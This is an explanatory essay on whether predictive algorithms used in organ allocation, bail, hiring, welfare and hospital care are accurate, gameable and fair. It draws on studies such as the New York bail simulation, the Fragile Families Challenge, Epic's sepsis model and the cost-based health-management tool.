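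In a talk for Data & Society, the researcher David Robinson recounts that Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with such a disease, made this objection at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. A simulation also showed that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would triple and the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. The committees rejected the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) instead links the patient's objection to a later plan, which matched donors and recipients by age. Wang and colleagues add that LYFT had an AUC of only 0.68, so it would have ranked about a third of patient pairs in the wrong order.

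But Grawe's main complaint was unfairness. Few people would probably neglect their kidneys to get a better place in the queue, since kidney failure can mean 12 hours a week on dialysis. The score never took effect, so nobody could observe how patients would have responded.

Rejecting LYFT also had a drawback. Marginal Revolution's *Optimizing Kidney Allocation* (2010) defended LYFT on the grounds that giving a 20-year-old kidney to a 60-year-old wastes much of the kidney's life. *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms* (Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini, 2025) estimates that the allocation system it studied added 9.29 years of life per transplant, compared with about 7.5 for random assignment and 14.08 for the best possible assignment. But most of the extra years under the best assignment would come from choosing relatively healthy patients, who would also live longer without a transplant.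 The system adopted in 2014 went back mostly to waiting time. It counts that time from the start of dialysis, which depends less on a patient's access to health care than the date of joining the list does.

Heart transplants provide stronger evidence of gaming, under a rule that was simple and public. In 2018 the US gave higher priority to patients supported by a balloon pump in the aorta. The share of patients with one then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026). Some of these patients may have had good medical reasons for the pump, but it carries risks, including bleeding. Strategic behaviour is therefore a problem for published rules as well as for machine learning. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying less on facts that doctors can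 manipulate and auditing a random sample of cases.

Engineers have also made some progress against gaming. In a simple model, a score gives weight $\beta$ to some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by an amount $d$ costs a person $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$. The person gains $\beta d$, so the best choice is

$$d = \frac{\beta}{c}$$

People therefore change a behaviour most when it counts heavily towards the score and is easy to change. If $c$ were the same for everyone, all scores would rise equally and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking becomes less accurate because some people, such as those with more time or better advice, can change their behaviour more easily than others.

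Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, used a model of this kind in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app recorded how participants used their phones and offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, say, having a high income. The researchers measured how hard it was to change each behaviour (sending more texts is easier than receiving more calls) and built a scoring rule that accounted for this difficulty. When they told participants how the rule worked, standard methods lost an average of 23% of their predictive performance, while the new method lost about 8%.

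That substantial improvement suggests that a lender could publish its rule without making the score useless. But the experiment was short compared with how long a credit score stays in use. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, point out that such methods assume fixed costs of manipulation, when in practice past decisions change them.

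People also adapt to tools they know nothing about. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, and found that people described themselves as more analytical when they thought an AI would assess them. In one study, the average self-rating on a seven-point scale was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment. That figure depends on the cut-off and ignores anyone who would have qualified only under human assessment. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

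### Whether appeals cancel the savings

Companies buy these tools largely to save staff time. Unilever saved 50,000 hours and more than $1 million by using HireVue to assess early-career applicants, according to *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*. Wang and colleagues argue that giving people a proper way to contest decisions would use up such savings, because someone has to explain the model and the data to the people affected, review their objections and correct mistakes. They judged that none of the eight tools offered this satisfactorily, and they suspect that cost was the reason.

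Appeals reduce the time a tool saves, but Wang and colleagues haven't shown that they generally cancel the saving. They don't give figures, and the result depends on how many people appeal. Suppose a tool saves an employer 15 minutes on each of 10,000 applications, or 2,500 hours, and rejects 8,000 people. If a tenth of them ask for a review and each review takes an hour, the reviews take 800 hours and the employer keeps about two-thirds of the saving. The saving disappears only if about 31% of them appeal. Complicated cases, such as accusations of benefit fraud, would take far more than an hour each.

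An employer can also keep appeals rare by telling applicants very little, so a low appeal rate doesn't prove that contestability is cheap.

### Bias audits of tools that may not work

Narayanan, one of the four authors, later criticized bias audits, the most common remedy for unfair tools. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, an essay for a 2026 collection, Narayanan (2025) argues that these audits have drawn attention away from whether hiring tools work. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance.

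A tool can be unbiased in this sense and still be useless. Software that picked a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women at random would have equal selection rates and so satisfy the four-fifths rule. Narayanan suspects that some real products do little better than random selection. When journalists tested Retorio, which assesses applicants from videos, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Narayanan thinks that making applicants perform for such a machine demeans them, even if the machine has no racial or gender bias.

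The essay doesn't dismiss the movement for algorithmic fairness, which helped persuade Amazon to scrap a CV screener that was biased against women. Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small fixes delay deeper reforms. The essay proposes asking a broader question, "How should we design algorithmic bureaucracies?" This question covers who sets the goals, how a rule puts them into practice and who applies the rule to individuals.

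The effect of a risk score depends partly on the organisation using it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though both groups saw similar increases in release within each county. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which an audit of the score alone would have missed.

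Setting a tool's goals is difficult too. Narayanan cites Charles Lindblom, who observed in 1959 that officials usually discover their priorities by comparing specific policies. A machine-learning tool needs its goal in advance, so a programmer may end up choosing it if officials haven't. Narayanan believes that organ allocation shifted towards maximising benefit in this way, with little public debate.

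### Detaining people for predicted acts

An older objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool. A court that jails a defendant before trial because of a high risk score is responding to something the defendant hasn't done. Legal scholars such as Antony Duff and Lucia Zedner have questioned whether a state that does this still respects people as responsible agents, who can choose not to commit the predicted crime. Narayanan presents this as an important debate without taking a side.

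The objection is at least as old as preventive detention, and it applies equally to a judge who relies on instinct. It doesn't apply to most other uses of prediction. For example, a hospital that offers extra care to a patient with a high risk score isn't holding anyone responsible for a future act.

Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson approach detention by weighing its harms, in work that Narayanan describes. They asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. If being jailed for a given period is a harm of size $D$, and the crime a harm of size $C$, detention does more good than harm only if the chance $p$ that it prevents the crime satisfies

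$$p > \frac{D}{C}$$

For example, if people thought a month in jail was half as bad as a serious assault, a court would need to be more than 50% sure that the month would prevent one. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that jail is so harmful that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify jailing them even briefly. Their evidence is rough because it comes from answers to hypothetical choices, but courts that use risk scores make the same trade-off without asking people how they weigh the two harms.

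### Replies from defenders of prediction

A judge who refuses bail because a defendant seems likely to flee is also making a prediction. Banning the software would leave the judge's prediction, which is harder to check. Narayanan cites a simulation by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions allowed courts to jail up to 42% fewer people without any increase in crime. This will not satisfy someone who rejects preventive detention altogether, but if courts are going to continue the practice, refusing a better prediction could keep more people in jail.

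Defenders also say that the proper comparison is with existing practice. This comparison matters in judging Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal to postpone hip and knee replacements for the 10% of patients at highest risk of dying and operate on healthier patients instead. The change would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would die within a year, but postpone surgery for 38,533 who would not. Wang and colleagues object that about 80% of the postponements would be wrong. But if the number of operations is fixed, someone has to wait under any system, and the patients treated instead would be less likely to die soon. Wang and colleagues' better objection is that a patient's risk of dying doesn't show how much the patient would gain from the operation.

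The case against prediction is hardest to make when resources are scarce. More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for organs, and refusing to predict who would benefit does not increase the supply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. They also accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

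That concession makes much of the dispute a question of evidence, and the burden of proof matters most where evidence is missing. Meehl's followers could reasonably demand that judges and recruiters justify their methods too. The best reason to ask more of developers is that they hold the data, and a company that keeps its results secret shouldn't benefit from the lack of evidence against it.

### Rules, lotteries and wider provision

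Wang and colleagues suggest several replacements, including simple published eligibility rules like those US states used for scarce COVID-19 vaccines. Officials put older people ahead of younger ones because age strongly predicts the risk of death, but they also put health workers near the front, partly to recognize the dangers those workers had faced. People could understand the categories, argue about them and estimate when their turn would come.

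Such rules are crude, and well-organised groups can lobby to be included in them. They may also lead to more deaths. According to one study that Narayanan cites, vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved far more lives than starting with the oldest, although it would have rewarded risky behaviour and put frail people further back in the queue. Published rules also invite manipulation, as the balloon pump example suggests. Björkegren and colleagues mention a Colombian welfare programme where local officials learned the eligibility rule. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

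A partial lottery chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It suits university places or research grants, where nobody can predict success very well. Suppose 300 qualified people apply for 100 places, and half of them would succeed. A lottery would produce about 50 successes, while a tool whose choices succeed 60% of the time would produce 60. But the lottery would give every qualified applicant the same one-in-three chance and leave far fewer ways to game the selection. Wang and colleagues think lotteries may be unsuitable for bail, where people in the same position should get the same treatment.

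Helping more people removes much of the need to choose among them. An agency might have places for 500 families and use a tool to select them. If 40% of the selected families are in serious need, the agency reaches 200 such families. With a better tool that raised this share to 44%, it would reach 20 more. If it instead spent the same money on 100 extra places, and 35% of the families who filled them were in serious need, it would reach 35 more.

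In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), Juan Carlos Perdomo finds that when help is very scarce and a tool already predicts even a small part of the variation in outcomes, expanding access usually does far more good than improving the predictions. This finding covers only the benefits, so an agency still has to compare the costs. It also assumes that most recipients would benefit from what the agency provides. Expanding child-welfare investigations, for example, would not help the extra families in the same way. Some kinds of help also can't be expanded quickly even with more money, such as transplants that depend on donated kidneys.

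## Are the tools more accurate than the people they advise?

In the studies that Meehl's followers pooled, statistical rules usually predicted at least as well as experts did. It is harder to tell whether current tools predict better than the judges, doctors and loan officers who use them, because the outcome is often known only for people who received a particular decision. Burgess studied 3,000 men whom Illinois had already paroled, so nobody could learn how the prisoners it kept inside would have behaved. Courts don't know whether jailed defendants would have come back for trial, and employers never see the work of applicants they reject. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for testing a new tool come from the same human decisions that the tool is supposed to improve.

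### Outcomes that nobody records

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical court files. Judges release 600 of them, and 60 of those (10%) miss their court date. The other 400 wait in jail. At least two different stories fit these records:

| Defendants who would miss court if released | Judges were guessing | Judges noticed real warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 600 released | 60 | 60 |
| Among the 400 jailed | 40 | 160 |
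| Among all 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 220 (22%) |

A tool trained on the released defendants estimates a 10% risk in both stories, and may well recommend releasing everyone. If the judges were guessing, that is good advice. If they had noticed something that wasn't in the file, following the tool would lead to 160 more missed hearings. The court can't tell which story is true, because its records contain only the first row.

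The usual remedy is to compare lenient and strict decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 108 of those released miss court, while a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000 and 88 miss court. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, the two groups of defendants should be alike. Researchers know whether each of the 900 people the lenient judge released came to court, so they can let the tool pick the 100 riskiest to jail and count how many of the other 800 missed court. If 40 of the tool's 100 missed court, then 68 of the other 800 did, compared with 88 of the strict judge's 800, so the tool has done better at the same release rate.

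This comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at noticing things that aren't in the file. It also provides no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

The recorded outcome may also be the wrong one to judge accuracy by. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model can predict re-arrest well but crime badly, because arrest rates differ by race even for offences that racial groups commit at similar rates. A judge who is trying to predict crime may look less accurate than a tool trained on arrests, simply because researchers check both against arrest records.

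### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of a machine-learning model with judges. It uses records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, then simulated a court that jailed people strictly in order of predicted risk. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the court could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime, or reduce both by smaller amounts.

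"Crime" in these two figures means failing to appear in court, which is the risk New York judges are supposed to assess (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Kleinberg and colleagues report that every category of crime, including violent crime, fell and that the court could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

Both figures depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, because even at an unchanged jailing rate, the simulated court releases some people whom real judges jailed. The researchers based these estimates on released defendants with similar records. They then used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to check whether information missing from the data was producing the result. The check supports the estimates for defendants near the borderline, but it provides little evidence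 about those whom almost every judge would jail.

The researchers also had to make assumptions about what judges want. A judge may release a risky defendant because the defendant has a small child at home, without having misjudged the risk. The researchers tested some other possible aims, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial inequity, and the model still did better than the judges. They couldn't test aims that weren't reflected in the data. The simulation also assumes that the court always follows the model, but real judges who see a score don't always follow it.

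Later work on the same courts supports the view that some judges predict badly. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about risk, given defendants' characteristics. This is a lower bound, so some of the other 80% may also predict badly.

This is good evidence that a model built for the purpose can rank defendants by flight risk better than New York's judges did on average. The tools courts buy may not be as good. *Psychological AI* notes that COMPAS, which courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 undisclosed variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This suggests that most of the variables add very little, though it doesn't show that judges would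 match COMPAS, since the workers weren't judges.

### Patients who look the same to the software

Even where a tool is more accurate on average, an expert may know better in particular cases. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way to find those cases. They sort people into groups whose members are, as far as any available model can tell, alike. Formally, if $X$ is the information the software has, $Y$ the outcome and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of available models, a group $S$ qualifies if every model $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

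$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),\,Y \mid X\in S)\big|\le\alpha$$

for some small $\alpha$. Inside such a group, a higher score from the software says almost nothing about who has the outcome. If the expert's opinion still does, the expert is adding something that the models lack.

In a hypothetical set of 100 chest X-rays that the software can't tell apart, 30 come from patients with a partly collapsed lung. The software's best prediction is 30% for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.21. A doctor who has examined the patients thinks 40 of them have the condition, and 24 of those 40 do, compared with 6 of the other 60. Predicting 60% for the first group and 10% for the second reduces the error to 0.15. If the doctor's judgments had been no better than chance, the method would have found no relationship between them and the condition, and the predictions would have stayed at 30%.

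In a real test on this diagnosis, the physicians weren't more accurate than the algorithms overall, but their judgement improved the predictions in groups that made up nearly 30% of patients. The researchers could identify these groups in advance, so hospitals could use the same method to decide when Meehl's broken-leg exception applies, instead of relying on how sure a doctor feels. Bail courts would find it harder to use, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, whereas a doctor's decision doesn't change whether a patient's lung has collapsed.

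### Six outcomes in 4,242 families

A tool can predict better than a judge and still be wrong about many people. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how well anyone can predict what happens in a person's life, and reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The contest used data from a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Contestants got 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also got six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

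The organisers scored the 160 teams by

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average outcome in the training data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everybody. The best entries reached about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the household's material hardship. For the other four outcomes (the child's grit, eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training) the best was about 0.05. An $R^2$ of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, and one of 0.05 by about 2.5%.

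A simple regression did nearly as well as the winning entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so a cleverer team is unlikely to have done much better with the same data.

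A tool with a low $R^2$ can still be useful. Burgess's parole score had an $R^2$ of about 0.23, calculated from the counts in Schuessler's table, yet it separated a group of men with a 1.5% violation rate from one with a 76% rate. Tools look especially weak by this measure when the outcome is rare. If half of families had a 2% chance of eviction and half had a 10% chance, a tool that sorted them perfectly into those two groups would have an $R^2$ of about 0.03. Only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, against 21% with a layoff, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)* argues that such differences make the contest's scores hard to compare. A fivefold difference in risk is useful to an agency that offers help with rent, but it is a poor reason to treat a particular family as if it were about to be evicted.

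The contest undermines the assumption that a complex model with thousands of variables will be much more accurate than a simple one that uses a few well-chosen facts. It doesn't contradict the bail study, because nobody asked social workers or teachers to predict the same children's outcomes, and they might have done worse than the regression.

### Why similar childhoods end differently

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They chose many of the families because the child's grades had turned out much better or worse than the winning model predicted. The lead interviewer in each case didn't know whether the child had done better or worse than predicted.

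They split the average squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

The first part is how much people with identical records differ in their outcomes, which is the leftover variation in Recht's derivation. The second is how far the model's prediction for such a group is from the group's true average outcome.

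Three of the children show where irreducible error comes from. Grades run from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted average | Actual average | What the data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents took her in |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, but the survey's lowest option was "not very close" |

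Charles's case is the hardest to forecast because the basement term came years after the last survey the models could use. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. Another student, Bella, struggled at school after her father died unexpectedly, which also happened after the last survey.

These stories come from hindsight, and some of the explanations may be wrong. Other children lose a parent and keep their grades up. But the mathematical part of the argument doesn't depend on them, and it shows why more data is not an obvious solution. Records on more people reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each person can reduce irreducible error, but they also give the model more to learn. With 1,000 facts, a model that includes every fact and every pair of facts has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the contestants had data on 2,121 children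 to learn from.

Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to be more accurate when they cover very short periods or when the same outcome in the past is a good guide to the future. Bail predictions cover only the time until trial, which may be part of the reason models do better at them than at predicting a child's grades six years later.

### Newer models and whole populations

The contest covered only six outcomes, which may have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

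Some things were much easier to predict, including the teenager's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). But the chosen models' median gain over a regression that used only one fact was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was 0.06. A regression using just the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted the teenager's height about as well as the complex models, whose results on height had first looked like a success.

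Deployed tools often train on far more people than these models did and predict only weeks or months ahead, which should make them more accurate. But they usually have less information about each person, and they have to predict for a later period than the one their training data covers. Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children from the same years, so their results are probably optimistic in that respect. They also left out the newest methods, such as models pretrained on many different tables of data.

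A Dutch contest tested whether very large amounts of data would improve predictions. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some trained models on survey data from 987 people whose outcomes were known. Others trained models on government registers covering about four million people, with details of their work, income, housing and relatives.

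| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new parents it found | 66% | 64% |
| Precision | 91% | 55% |
| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The F1 score combines the first two rows, and a perfect score is 1. The scores aren't directly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model also had a smaller error when the researchers tested both models on the same people. The survey model's main advantage was that it could use people's answers about whether they intended to have a child. Using that answer alone gave an F1 score of 0.64, better than most of the survey entries.

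Complex models did better here than in the American contest. The best ones scored about three times as high as a regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. Part of that gap probably comes from the choice of threshold, because several teams tuned theirs to maximize F1, while the regression flagged only people with a probability above 50%. When just 15% of people have a child, a basic regression rarely gives anyone a probability that high.

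Two entries used the kind of model behind modern chatbots, including a language model trained on life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a 24-billion-parameter language model, in the hope that what the model learned from general text will make up for small surveys. The Dutch contest ended in October 2024, and current language models are far stronger than those available then. They may predict better from the same registers, but the data would still leave out any unrecorded intention to have a child, and the outcome depends partly on luck.

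Sivak and colleagues estimated how much chance limits prediction by simulating conception, miscarriage and failed contraception in couples whose plans were perfectly known. Even then, the best possible F1 score on the registers was between 0.88 and 0.96. So chance explains some of the shortfall from a perfect score, and missing information or imperfect methods probably explain much of the rest. Training on more people won't fix the shortfall, since the register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 cases.

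### Epic's sepsis model

Researchers ran all of these tests on data that resemble the training data, but a hospital that buys a tool needs to know whether it works on its own patients. In 2017 Epic, a large American maker of electronic health records, released a model to warn of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early warning matters because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with about a 4% increase in deaths. According to Wang and colleagues, Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the single version designed for all hospitals.

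*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests. The lowest is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest matches the top of the range Epic claimed. The model may therefore have worked as advertised in some hospitals. The score depended on the patients, the hospital's records and how researchers defined sepsis, as well as on the software, so it was a mistake to treat one figure as a property of the software alone.

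The first version of the sepsis model used the same fixed weights at every hospital. Version 2, released in November 2022, combines many decision trees and trains on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version seems to be much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Results still varied a lot between institutions, and staff got many alerts for patients who didn't have sepsis.

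A model with a high AUC can easily raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 2,000 patients develop sepsis. A model with an AUC of about 0.9 might catch 80 of those 100 while wrongly flagging 15% of the others. It would flag 365 patients, and 285 of them (78%) wouldn't have sepsis. The AUC also doesn't show whether an alert came before the nurse noticed the sepsis, which is what matters in deciding whether the tool outperforms the staff.

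*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pools outside tests of five Epic models, which predict outcomes such as sepsis, readmission and missed appointments. The models' AUCs were lower and more variable than Epic's own figures.

### Different places and later years

The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, shows another way a tool can fail in a new place. Its developers built it using 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

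A tool may still rank defendants well in a place where violent offending is rarer. Suppose it flags 30% of defendants who would commit a violent offence and 5% of those who wouldn't. In a place where 5% of all defendants would commit one, 24% of those flagged would do so. If only 0.5% of all defendants would, the share among those flagged falls to about 3%. The AUC is the same in both places, so a vendor who tested only the AUC would miss the problem. The tool's calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, has failed in the second place. A judge there who had learned from training materials that a flag means a one-in-four chance of violence would greatly overestimate the risk.

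Tools also go out of date. The risks attached to scores in the 1938 Illinois parole table had changed, which yearly corrections could fix. Simpa's form-only model for solar loans had lost much of its ability to tell good customers from bad ones, and adjusting its percentages wouldn't have restored that. An organisation that tracks only the overall rate of defaults or missed hearings might notice the first problem but overlook the second.

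Neither example gives a general rate of decay. Simpa's model was applied to new markets as well as later years, and change might be much slower in a hospital with a stable population.

### Tests that would settle the question

The most direct solution to selective labels is to record outcomes for a random share of the people a tool or its user would turn down. The bank from the loan example could approve 500 randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. If 30% defaulted, at €4,000 per default and €1,000 earned on each good loan, the bank would lose €250,000. It would learn the default rate among the people it normally refuses, accurate to about four percentage points, which is enough to tell whether it is right to refuse them. If loan officers had written down their own predictions first, the bank could also compare their accuracy with the tool's on the same people.

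Courts can't release dangerous defendants at random, but they could randomize release in cases that judges consider borderline, where a better prediction is also most likely to change the decision. Where even this is unacceptable, researchers have to rely on statistical methods, such as those D'Amour discusses, that estimate a tool's performance from human decisions. These methods have already been tried on criminal-justice data.

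Before relying on a tool, a hospital or court should also test it on its own cases. It can run the software for some months without showing anyone the scores, then compare the scores with what happens. Staff who saw the scores might act on them and prevent the outcomes the test is meant to count. Salganik and colleagues recommend checking complex models against simple ones and against experts in the same setting, which takes little extra work once the data are there. But a county with 2,000 defendants a year and a violent reoffending rate of 0.5% would see only about ten cases a year, too few to measure a tool's accuracy well. Small counties would need to pool their results with similar ones.

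Outside researchers also need access to the data, since vendors have an interest in good results. Researchers could test Epic's model because hospitals held both the scores and the patients' records. In hiring, the vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the performance reviews, and a researcher needs both. Employers could solve much of this problem by buying a tool only if the contract lets an independent researcher link the two.

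## Does an accurate score lead to a good decision?

A tool that predicts accurately for a hospital's own patients, year after year, can still lead to bad decisions. The outcome it predicts may be a poor substitute for what the hospital cares about. Even an accurate forecast of which patients will get worse doesn't show which of them the hospital can help.

### Costs in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems choose patients using software that typically predicts how much each patient's care will cost. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested one of them on the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm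 used to manage the health of populations*, 2019).

The tool forecast patients' costs, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, for example $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for its programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

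The tool did not use race. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poor patients often struggle to get to a doctor even when insured, and Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. A tool that accurately predicts Black patients' costs will therefore underestimate how ill they are.

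To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real tool would probably change the mix less, because the simulation used health records from the year the tool was meant to predict and made swaps in only one direction.

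A second experiment better shows what a new target can achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the target, and then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
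| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding both expensive patients and sick ones. A developer who compared them only on accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which one to use, even though the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high under one model as under another.

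The hospital asked doctors to consider every patient scoring above the 55th percentile for the programme, which gave them a chance to correct the tool. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. This test used stored records, so it doesn't show what happened to patients. The researchers began working with the manufacturer, unpaid, to include better targets in a future version.

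### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system in the project learned rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule correctly described the records, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

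A model trained on such records learns an average over the care $a$ that patients with facts $x$ happened to receive:

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,a)$$

Suppose 95% of asthmatic patients get intensive care and 5% of those die, while 30% of the asthmatic patients who don't get it die. The overall death rate for asthmatics is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 6%. Since about 11% of all patients in the data died, the model would rate asthmatics as being at lower risk than average and recommend sending them home. To decide whether to do that, the hospital needs the 30% figure, because it is closer to the risk asthmatics would face if sent home.

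An ordinary accuracy test would not catch the mistake. The asthmatic patients in the test records also received intensive care, so a model that treats asthma as protective scores better than a corrected one. Limiting the model to facts that affect the outcome, as some safety engineers advise, would not have prevented the mistake either, because asthma did affect these patients' survival, partly by getting them into intensive care.

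The project's most accurate systems were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided not to use them on patients. It knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but it couldn't read the networks to check for similar problems. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The logistic regression model had the same asthma problem, but the team could fix it by changing the weight for asthma.

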